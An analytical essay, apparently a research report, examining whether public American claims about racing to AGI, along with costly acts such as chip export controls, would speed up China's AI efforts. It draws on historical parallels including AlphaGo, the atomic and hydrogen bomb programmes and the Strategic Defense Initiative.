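Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The British chiefs of staff judged Germany's plans by its rate of rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Political leaders gave more weight to vivid, personal evidence, especially meetings. Private talks with Gorbachev helped change Reagan's view of Soviet aims and made him take Gorbachev's costly concessions seriously. Hitler's occupation of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 was also a costly act, but it shocked Neville Chamberlain partly because it broke assurances Hitler had given him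 personally.

Costly actions often failed to settle arguments. Gorbachev's concessions did not reassure Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

If China's government works the same way, its analysts will focus on American chips, power stations and data centres, while Xi Jinping will care more about what Trump tells him in person than about the wording of the AI Action Plan. The analysts could also repeat a circular argument that Yarhi-Milo found in American intelligence reports, in which analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. A Chinese analyst who assumes that America is racing might overestimate its hidden computing power and treat the estimate as proof that it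 is racing.

Yarhi-Milo found that leaders do not discount talk that carries no risk for the speaker, as the theory says they should. But she left out public statements that could hurt a leader politically at home, so her finding mostly concerns what leaders say to each other in private. All her cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships, because too few records are available from the dictatorships.

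### When harm makes people more determined

A costly act can make a rival more determined as well as better informed. In February 2016, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang gave 1,761 Americans a scenario about a dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. Support for using military force to uphold American claims was 40% among those who read only the background and 64% among those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept military deaths from 27% to 38%. If threats and force simply deterred people by raising the harm they expected from a conflict, these shares should have fallen.

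The attack might have changed people's minds only by revealing that China was aggressive. To test this, the researchers told two more groups that a Chinese plane had flown dangerously close to an American one. In one version the planes missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups judged China's strength and intentions similarly, but 46% supported force after the near miss and 58% after the collision. When the pilot died in a storm on a routine flight, support did not rise.

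People therefore seem to have reacted to a loss China had caused. Judging by the reasons people gave, the attack and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. An earlier trial in China produced similar results.

No group in the experiment read about a threatening speech without also reading about a dangerous act. Dafoe and colleagues describe historical cases in which words alone seemed to provoke. In 1870, Otto von Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. But such cases also involved older quarrels, and the largest effects in the experiment followed a killing. An AGI declaration takes nothing from China. Chip controls kill nobody, but they are closer to the provocations in the experiment because they do deliberate, public damage.

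### AlphaGo, a demonstration without a threat

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program DeepMind had built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The victory was neither a declaration nor a hostile act. Chinese officers learned something from it about what the technology could do, which DeepMind could hardly have faked, but nothing about American plans.

The Chinese military held a workshop within a month on what the match meant for command and decision-making, according to the website *Plain Sight / After Dark*. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, also reports high-level seminars and symposiums. She observes that Chinese strategists usually learn from other countries' wars but this time learned from a game. They took AlphaGo as a sign that machines could help command armies, and some expected combat to eventually become too fast for human minds.

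Some Chinese military researchers linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, even though DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Patell and Guest take this finding from a 2025 Columbia University dissertation by Xiao. If this habit of linking companies to the state continues, a new model from an American company could alarm Chinese officers even if nobody in Washington mentions it.

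AlphaGo's effect on national policy is less clear. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan for the country to lead the world in AI. The plan later alarmed many Americans. The website *Neuron Makers* recounts the investor Kai-Fu Lee's argument that AlphaGo did for China what the Soviet satellite Sputnik did for the United States, and says that China responded within months. But the plan came less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which is very little time to write a national strategy.

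The match against Lee Sedol came sixteen months before the plan, so it could have had more influence. But China already had other AI efforts under way. Kania, writing in June 2017, described several earlier national plans that involved AI, a national deep-learning laboratory led by the technology company Baidu, and a new AI "mega-project". Even in Lee's account, China had been preparing for years. AlphaGo may have made AI a higher priority or brought the plan forward, but the dates don't show that China would have had no plan without it.

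AlphaGo's victory shows that a demonstration can make a rival's army think hard about AI without anyone making a threat, but it doesn't show how much a threat would have added. The victory was also unusually vivid in China, where Go was invented. *Plain Sight / After Dark* says that Americans saw it as an achievement in board games and that Trump proposed cutting government funding for AI research the following year. A data centre in Texas wouldn't make the same impression on a Chinese general, even if it mattered far more.

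### The chip controls

The clearest costly acts in the AI competition are the American controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022. The latest rule, which covers data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, took effect on 19 November 2026, too late to have influenced most of what China has done so far.

On the Brookings podcast, recorded in June 2026, the China specialist Kyle Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories and made it harder for them to train models on an American scale. He says they have also given Chinese policymakers more reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Edelman adds that restrictions on chips have helped force Chinese developers to become more efficient. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of DeepSeek, whose researchers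 used Nvidia chips more efficiently and so needed much less computing to train their models.

China is trying to replace American chips while using as many of them as it can get. CSIS noted that DeepSeek's models still depended on American hardware. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, found evidence that the Chinese military was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American chips.

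Anthropic pointed out that China's drive for self-reliance is older than the export controls. Kania described an "intensified drive for indigenous innovation" in 2017. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy, but nobody knows exactly how much of the later investment they caused.

A bigger chip industry also doesn't mean that China is racing to AGI. Chan says that the Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and all of these need a reliable supply of chips. The controls could have pushed China strongly towards making its own chips without persuading anyone in Beijing that AGI would be decisive.

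Some of America's friends have similar worries about dependence. Edelman says that European officials at the Munich Security Conference feared relying on American AI companies, having seen both the United States and China use technology as a weapon. They wondered what would happen if Washington cut off their access. This worry didn't require an American claim that AGI would bring victory over Europe.

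### When words explain the act

Chinese officials had to respond to the controls and the reasons for them together. Biden's officials reportedly adopted the controls partly because they thought AGI would be decisive. Trump's officials have often used the race to explain why they want more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies, according to the podcast's host, Ryan Hass.

Edelman thinks American talk of a race is largely an after-the-fact justification for policy. If he is right, the controls would remain without the speeches, and China would still have much of its reason to make its own chips. But he also thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China". Chinese officials may therefore take seriously a phrase that some Americans use mainly for political convenience.

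Words can also change what an act seems to mean. A chip ban might be meant to keep chips out of missiles, to protect American companies' lead or to keep China permanently weak. Suppose Chinese leaders put a 20% chance on the last motive. If all three motives would lead to the same ban, the ban alone leaves that estimate at 20%. A speech about dominance without a ban also leaves it at 20% if politicians make such speeches regardless of what they intend.

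Now suppose the ban and the speech come together. A government that wanted to keep China weak would give such a speech alongside the ban 90% of the time, while a government with narrower aims would do so only 40% of the time, to avoid frightening China unnecessarily. The estimate then rises from 20% to 36%. In this example, neither the ban nor the speech would have changed the estimate alone, so the increase can't be divided between them.

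One rough test is to compare China's response to the Biden and Trump administrations. The Biden administration introduced the controls but said little in public about its beliefs on AGI, while the Trump administration talked loudly about a race and allowed the H200 sales. If acts matter most, Chinese efforts should have grown faster after October 2022 than after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and if words matter most, they should have grown faster after the Action Plan. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and DeepSeek released R1 six months before the Action Plan, so faster growth after either date could have other causes. Chip factories also take years to plan and build, so one that opened in late 2025 might be a response to the controls of 2022.

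## The atomic bomb: fear of Germany and the Soviet response to Hiroshima

The early history of the atomic bomb offers better evidence than the chip controls do, because historians can now read many of the governments' secret orders and compare them with what rivals had just said or done. People who argue about AGI often cite two races from this period. The United States and Britain first hurried to build a bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one. The Soviet Union later hurried to match the bomb that the United States had already dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

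### The race against Germany

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. He kept the idea secret for years. At the end of 1938, scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939 and signed by Albert Einstein. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

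This fear was reasonable in 1939. Germany had made the discovery, it had uranium and some of the world's best physicists, and it went to war within a month of the letter. Scientists in several countries were also working on the same problem. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in 1940 that a bomb needed only kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, working from a paper Peierls had published, arrived at 10 kilograms. It would have been rash to assume that no German could do the same calculation. A German monopoly could lose the war, which was a greater risk than wasting money on an unnecessary project.

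The American government still moved slowly. According to the online essay *Are you really in a race?*, Roosevelt approved the atomic programme on 9 October 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. By then a British committee had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and the work might take two or three years. Roosevelt's adviser Vannevar Bush briefed him on the committee's report, and this briefing seems to have had more effect than Einstein's warning. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

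Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. The essay gives other reasons. A bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the workers and materials. Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Historians still disagree about whether he miscalculated, hid what he knew or never tried very hard. A small research project of perhaps 1,000 people continued.

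The Americans did not learn of the German decision for more than two years. Their scientists achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, six months after that decision, so they did most of the work on the bomb after Germany had dropped out.

The mistake was hard to correct because Germany did have a small project. A plant near Berlin was producing uranium metal, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, eventually had it bombed. Even an accurate spy report of such a plant couldn't have shown whether the metal was for a laboratory experiment or a weapon. The absence of alarming news didn't help much either. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project from Britain, doubted from the start that his work there was justified, but in *Joseph Rotblat* he recalls staying because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

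Groves sent a mission, code-named Alsos, to Europe to learn how far Germany had got towards a bomb. Late in 1944 it found that Germany had no bomb and no large programme to build one. Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that this removed his whole reason for being at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren describes him in *Retrospective* as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

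Others had also joined mainly because of Germany, but they found reasons to stay. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so he never made the case for stopping to the other scientists.

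The fear of a German bomb was not a self-fulfilling prophecy, though critics of AI races sometimes treat it as one. The belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb was false in 1942 and remained false. The Manhattan Project didn't provoke Germany, because German scientists knew so little about it. Heisenberg, whom the British were holding in a bugged country house, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. If Roosevelt had announced in 1942 that the first country to build an atomic bomb would win the war, Speer, the German armaments minister, might have questioned his physicists more closely about building one.

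The case shows that a government can build a weapon to beat a rival that isn't racing to build one, and that the project can continue after the fear behind it has gone. By analogy, proof that China was not racing to AGI might come too late to stop an American programme, because by then the programme would have other supporters and uses.

*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without the war and the fear of Hitler, Congress probably would not have spent so much on physics. But the ten-year figure is little more than a guess, because Britain had decided to build a bomb and Soviet physicists were already interested.

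### Stalin's slow start

Concern about a German bomb also influenced the Soviet Union. In September 1942, three months after Germany had decided against a large programme, Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. One reason was intelligence about German research, according to The New York Review of Books. A young Soviet physicist had also noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on the subject.

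Soviet spies had supplied much better information a year earlier. The British committee's report, which estimated how much uranium a bomb needed and how long it would take to build, reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, distrusted the spies because their material seemed too good. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book of the same name, quotes a KGB officer as saying Beria suspected that the enemy was trying to trick the Soviet Union into wasting enormous resources on something that would never work.

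Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet project early in 1943, had trouble finding staff during the war. In May 1945 he and Beria asked for about 400 more people for his laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about 1,000 people or fewer, similar in size to the German one. Yet Moscow already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and a forecast that the Americans would test it in July. Stalin knew far more about the American project than the Americans had ever known about the German one, but he didn't consider a Soviet bomb urgent.

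On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Britain's foreign secretary heard only "Thank you", and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin just nodded. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin then talked privately about speeding up the Soviet project. But Holloway knows of no change before Hiroshima to the planned date of the Soviet attack on Japan, which Stalin might have brought forward if he had expected the bomb to end the war soon. Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours after Hiroshima.

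### What Hiroshima changed

Exactly two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a top-secret decree creating a nine-member Special Committee under Beria and a new directorate to run the atomic project's laboratories, mines and factories (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). The decree gave the project its own line in the state budget and freed its institutes from registering their staff with the finance authorities. No outside organisation could interfere with the project or ask for information about it without special permission. The decree also put Beria in charge of all Soviet spying abroad on atomic bombs.

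In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country, yet the bomb was now "Problem Number One" in internal documents. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were looking for it or mining it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. The project was bound to grow somewhat as it moved from laboratory research to mines and reactors, but the request for 400 people in May 1945 shows that its leaders didn't expect anything like this growth so soon.

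Hiroshima showed Stalin, as no speech could have, that the bomb worked, that the Americans would use it, and that it was more destructive than he had expected. His agents had predicted a yield of only 5 kilotons for the July test.

Stalin was worried about the American monopoly on the bomb because he expected the United States to use it to dictate the terms of the peace. He doesn't seem to have feared an imminent attack. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin expected another great war only in twenty or thirty years. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and Carnegie Quarterly says that Fuchs's reports showed how few bombs it had, with nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

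Stalin responded to Hiroshima by building a bomb and by trying to show that nobody could intimidate him. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe. In Holloway's view this broke up the wartime alliance faster than Stalin intended, and the blockade of Berlin helped bring about NATO. A Chinese government that felt threatened by American claims about AGI might likewise become harder to negotiate with, even if it couldn't speed up its own laboratories.

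The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, though Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947. The design was largely a copy of the American one. Carnegie Quarterly cites estimates that without spies the bomb would have taken until 1951 or 1952.

### Whether candour would have helped

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Western governments to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and to treat it as a shared danger. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he started his book, but by the end he had concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb no matter how he was told about the American one. He still thinks a frank talk at Potsdam could have reduced the mistrust that followed, though he admits that Stalin might have taken it as a threat, since it would have amounted to saying "We have something you don't have."

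After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union held no serious talks about the bomb until June 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control to the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

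Stalin's response partly supports the view that rivals race anyway. He already had a project and would have wanted a bomb in any case, but Hiroshima turned a laboratory effort into the country's first priority within two weeks.

### The hydrogen bomb announcement

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but nearly everyone in government was surprised, as the physicist Herbert York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Some wanted to respond with a "superbomb" that would fuse light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones and would be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

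In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years. But they argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, America's atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They wanted the government to declassify enough information to announce publicly that it was holding back. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build the weapon.

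Supporters of the hydrogen bomb said that the Soviets were bound to build one and might already be ahead. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about any Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the Soviets tested a device in August 1953.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or super-bomb", as History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* records. Physics Today's *the secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* points out that nobody had yet invented a way to make one. Truman didn't claim that the bomb would let America dominate anyone, but his announcement is still much closer than Hiroshima to a declaration about AGI, because both concern a weapon that doesn't exist at the time of the announcement.

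Soviet scientists had known about the idea of a hydrogen bomb since the mid-1940s, and from 1948 two groups were studying possible designs. In the summer of 1949 they recommended going ahead. Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test, did nothing. After Truman's announcement appeared in the New York Times, he immediately asked for draft decrees. He told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and very expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

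According to *The Race Accelerates* by German Goncharov, who spent his career at the main Soviet weapons laboratory, Beria's committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered work on a one-megaton bomb, with a smaller model to be tested in June 1952. Goncharov also records that talk alone had an effect in 1945, when a press report that a superbomb might be possible unnerved the leaders of the Soviet project, who then had questions put to Bohr.

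Truman's January directive was only to continue existing work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he ordered an all-out effort six weeks later, influenced by Fuchs's confession that he had spied for the Soviet Union. Moscow had already given its own order on 26 February, in response to Truman's announcement rather than to new American factories.

*Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) says instead that the successful Soviet atomic test inspired the new programme. The test did free people for other work, but five months passed without a decision, and Beria then acted within days of Truman's announcement. *Research note*, a journal article based on American documents, observed that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. The Russian archives that Goncharov later used are better evidence because they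 contain the orders themselves.

This is the clearest case in the early nuclear record of a public statement speeding up a rival. It also partly fits the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In January 1950 some Americans wrongly feared that the Soviets had a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. A month later the Soviets did have one, largely because of the American president's own announcement. The fit is only partial because the Soviets already had two groups of physicists at work and a recommendation to proceed. Beria might have acted on that recommendation later that year anyway, once the atomic test was done.

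### York and Sakharov

York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken Oppenheimer's advice. He assumed the Soviets would have carried on despite American restraint. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton bomb that worked by fission alone. It was at least as powerful as the device the Soviets tested in August 1953, which used some fusion but was not a true superbomb. York argued that the Soviet test would then have set off an American crash programme, with better computers and more political support than the real one had in 1950.

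In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test a superbomb in 1955, as they really did, and the Americans test one between September 1955 and April 1956. In the case he thinks most likely, the Soviets don't test one until 1957 or 1958, because they have no American success to spur them on. The United States keeps its ability to retaliate in both cases. York gave mutual restraint much less than an even chance, but thought the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

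According to the archives, Soviet scientists learned almost nothing from the first American superbomb test, in November 1952, though York suspected that its fallout had helped them. They weren't even sure what kind of bomb it was, but Beria still told them to redouble their efforts. A 15-megaton American test in March 1954 convinced them that an efficient design existed, and they found their own by the end of April. This supports York's view that American success hastened Soviet success. But Soviet physicists had already sketched a two-stage bomb, a step towards the successful design, that January, so without the March test the delay could have been shorter than he supposed.

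Andrei Sakharov, who conceived the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead regardless and would have treated a pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) notes that he dismissed the idea of an agreement not to build the weapon.

York and Sakharov could both be right, although people often quote them against each other. York assumes that Stalin would not have stopped, as Sakharov claims, and argues that holding back was safe anyway. They differ mainly on whether an American pause would have slowed the Soviets down. The record supports York on this, because Beria did not act on his scientists' recommendation until Truman spoke. Sakharov knew how the physicists thought, but he was a junior scientist in 1950 and did not attend Stalin's discussions. The American Institute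 of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* records that he believed all his life that his weapons work had been necessary, which may have made him more inclined to think it unavoidable.

York's argument depends on what happens to a country that holds back while its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give that country the worst result in their game, but York thought the United States would have done much better, because it already had enough atomic bombs to devastate the Soviet Union. His reasoning applies to AGI only if nuclear deterrence still works once AGI exists, as Fearon expects.

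### From the bomb to AGI

Hiroshima is weak evidence about the effect of declarations, because it showed the bomb destroying a city and nobody has used AGI to do that. If anything, the years before it suggest that leaders can ignore even excellent information about a rival's weapon until they see it work. Truman's 1950 announcement about the hydrogen bomb had a quick effect partly because the United States had already shown that it could turn a physicist's idea into a bomb. The announcement also came with an order to a government agency, whereas a company leader who declares that AGI will decide the future has no state programme to direct.

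An exaggerated boast can also provoke a rival. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country was turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". According to *Are you really in a race?*, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviets had four, while it had about forty. Khrushchev's boast was believable because the Soviet Union had tested such a missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, so the boast alone doesn't explain the American build-up.

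The technologies also differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. An atomic test also shows clearly, on a particular day, whether the bomb works. AI improves through a series of products, and no single release will necessarily convince a sceptical leader that everything has changed.

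Like the Soviet Union in 1950, China in 2026 has capable laboratories of its own and plenty of proof that the existing technology works. But its leaders are closer to Beria's position in 1941 when they judge whether AGI would let one country dominate the rest, because they have other people's predictions and good reason to wonder whether somebody is trying to make them waste their money.

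## The Strategic Defense Initiative: responses to a weapon that was only announced

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced on television that the United States would try to build a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. He acknowledged that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades (*Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1983), but he hoped that a defence would one day make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in *The Star Wars Speech*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). Nobody knew how to build such a defence when the plan was announced. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. According to the Center for History and New Media, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on it by the end of the century and had no working system.

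SDI is a closer match for an AGI declaration than Hiroshima or Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb within three years of that announcement but never built SDI, so other governments were always responding to a weapon they only expected. SDI was also supposed to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, as some people claim AGI would. But Reagan said that "we seek neither military superiority nor political advantage", as quoted in the Macau Daily Times, which is nearly the opposite of the 2025 AI Action Plan's talk of "global dominance".

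### Why a shield looked dangerous

The best-known Soviet fear was that SDI could let the United States strike first without risking retaliation. A shield that would fail against a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American surprise attack. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, points out that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

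*The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) describes another fear, which most histories leave out, that SDI could be used to attack. SDI's researchers were studying lasers and particle beams that could destroy missiles from orbit. Soviet officials thought the same beams, which they called "space-strike weapons", might burn cities or knock out command centres without warning. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon.

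Some Americans agreed that the beams could do this. Two analysts at a think tank calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down a country's cities in minutes to hours. Physicists who briefed the State Department the following March thought nuclear weapons would destroy cities much more effectively, so the United States could credibly deny any such intention. Reagan gave Gorbachev this assurance at Reykjavik in October 1986. It had little effect because, as Gorbachev had told Reagan in his letter, he judged a weapon by its "capabilities" and not by "public statements regarding its mission".

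Many Soviet scientists doubted that SDI would work. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Yet in March 1986 Gorbachev was still telling his advisers to "overcome our obsession" with SDI. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later wrote, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." China's leaders may likewise take American claims about AGI seriously even if their own AI researchers are sceptical.

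### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union built much less than this alarm suggests. Podvig reconstructs its response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's plan within days but did little else about it that year. Kataev's notes on the commission that oversaw military industry list about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American plan.

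Moscow reacted much faster to a weapon that was being tested. In 1984 the United States twice tested an aircraft-launched anti-satellite missile. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon.

The main response to SDI came on 15 July 1985, more than two years after the speech. The government approved two large packages of research, called D-20 and SK-1000. D-20 covered missile defences on the ground and SK-1000 covered weapons in space. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a shield of its own, and the government did not commit itself to building one. Podvig found that most of the projects were older than the packages:

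| Project | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Moscow missile defence (A-135)** | Approved in 1978 | Entered trial service in 1989 |
| **Space-based laser (Skif)** | 1976 | Work stopped by September 1987 |
| **Space-based satellite interceptor (Kaskad)** | 1976 | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| **Space mines (Kamin)** | 1985 | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| **Ground-launched satellite interceptor (Naryad-V)** | 1985 | One interceptor test, in 1990 |

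SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet space rocket and satellite then in development, and even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry grouped them with the anti-SDI work to make their funding more secure.

Some old projects did speed up. The July 1985 decision required a Skif spacecraft to fly as early as 1986, although engineers could have little more than a mock-up ready by then. The rocket wasn't ready until May 1987. By that time Gorbachev was trying to get space weapons banned, and officials had cancelled the most weapon-like experiments on board. The 80-ton craft failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific.

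### Who gained from the American plan

Soviet politicians and generals worried about SDI, but the defence industry was enthusiastic. One design bureau had no intercontinental missile under development, so it proposed Albatros, a missile whose gliding warhead would evade an American shield. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but Russia tested the warhead again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American missile defence system.

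In 1989 and 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry tried to cancel IS-MU, an improved anti-satellite weapon. The industry saved it by arguing that the country would need it against SDI's satellites, or as a bargaining chip. By then the United States was cutting back SDI and had shifted from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets.

Soviet officials who thought missile defences would make war more likely had no alternative plan to offer in 1985. According to Podvig, political leaders weren't confident they could control their defence industry, which was one reason they wanted the United States to limit SDI. If the American programme shrank, Soviet companies and ministries would lose their best argument.

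Kataev's papers show that an American announcement strengthened the advocates of new weapons in the Soviet Union. Critics of AGI declarations have little evidence of the same effect in China. But the July 1985 packages mostly helped people who already knew what they wanted to build, as Beria's hydrogen bomb decision did in 1950. An American announcement may have less effect in a country where nobody already has a project to fund.

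### Cheaper answers

Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. The resulting programmes, which the government approved in 1987, included engines that burned for a shorter time, giving lasers less chance to hit a climbing missile. Engineers also planned to spin missiles to spread a laser's heat, release decoys and attack the American satellites. Soviet officials estimated that the anti-satellite programme would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The government kept the missile protections as contingency plans and never deployed them.

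For a country that fears a rival's AGI, the cheap responses would be espionage and sabotage. The Soviet experience therefore makes a full race to match the rival look less likely. It isn't entirely reassuring, because a frightened government might start hacking data centres at once, whereas the Soviet Union had no reason to attack American satellites before a war.

### Whether SDI forced concessions

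Some Americans say that SDI helped win the Cold War by threatening the Soviet Union with a technological contest that its economy could not sustain, which forced Gorbachev to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, takes the milder view that he always felt it played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. If they are right, announcing a superweapon can benefit the country that announces it even if nobody ever builds it.

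The strongest evidence for their view comes from Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would limit SDI. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. That looks like an attempt to trade missiles for limits on SDI. Podvig replies that Soviet leaders wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them, and he found no sign in the documents that they ever considered such a trade. Kataev's papers are a better guide to weapons projects than to Gorbachev's private reasoning, so this part of Podvig's case is weaker than his account of what the Soviet Union built.

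The timing favours Podvig, however. If fear of SDI produced concessions, they should have come when the fear was greatest. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks after November 1984 with much the same positions it had held in 1983. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At the Washington summit later that year, after his government had approved the cheap countermeasures, he told Reagan "I think you're wasting money" but said Reagan could deploy SDI if he wanted to.

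Westwick thinks the Soviets took longer to back down. Moscow kept linking SDI to a treaty on long-range missiles until 1989, and dropped the link only after Gorbachev had removed opponents from the Defence Ministry and the Politburo. Westwick also suggests that the Reykjavik summit might have produced radical cuts in nuclear weapons if the Soviets had not feared SDI. On that view, announcing SDI delayed the agreements that its admirers say it brought about.

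Podvig doubts the economic argument too. Most of the Soviet projects existed before SDI or never got beyond paper designs, so he finds no evidence that responding to SDI added much to the burden of military spending. He warns, however, that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable.

### Four scientists write to Deng Xiaoping

Reagan's speech did not mention China, but Chinese ministries and research institutes immediately held meetings about it. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a history of China's space programme, reports that some Chinese scientists saw SDI as a way to preserve American superiority by advancing new technologies and the American economy. These scientists worried more about falling behind than about missiles.

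Officials and experts then argued for almost three years. One group wanted a large investment in advanced technology, while the other wanted to wait until the economy was stronger and, according to the Chinese news site Kankanews, borrow technology from abroad in the meantime. Because they couldn't agree, policy didn't change.

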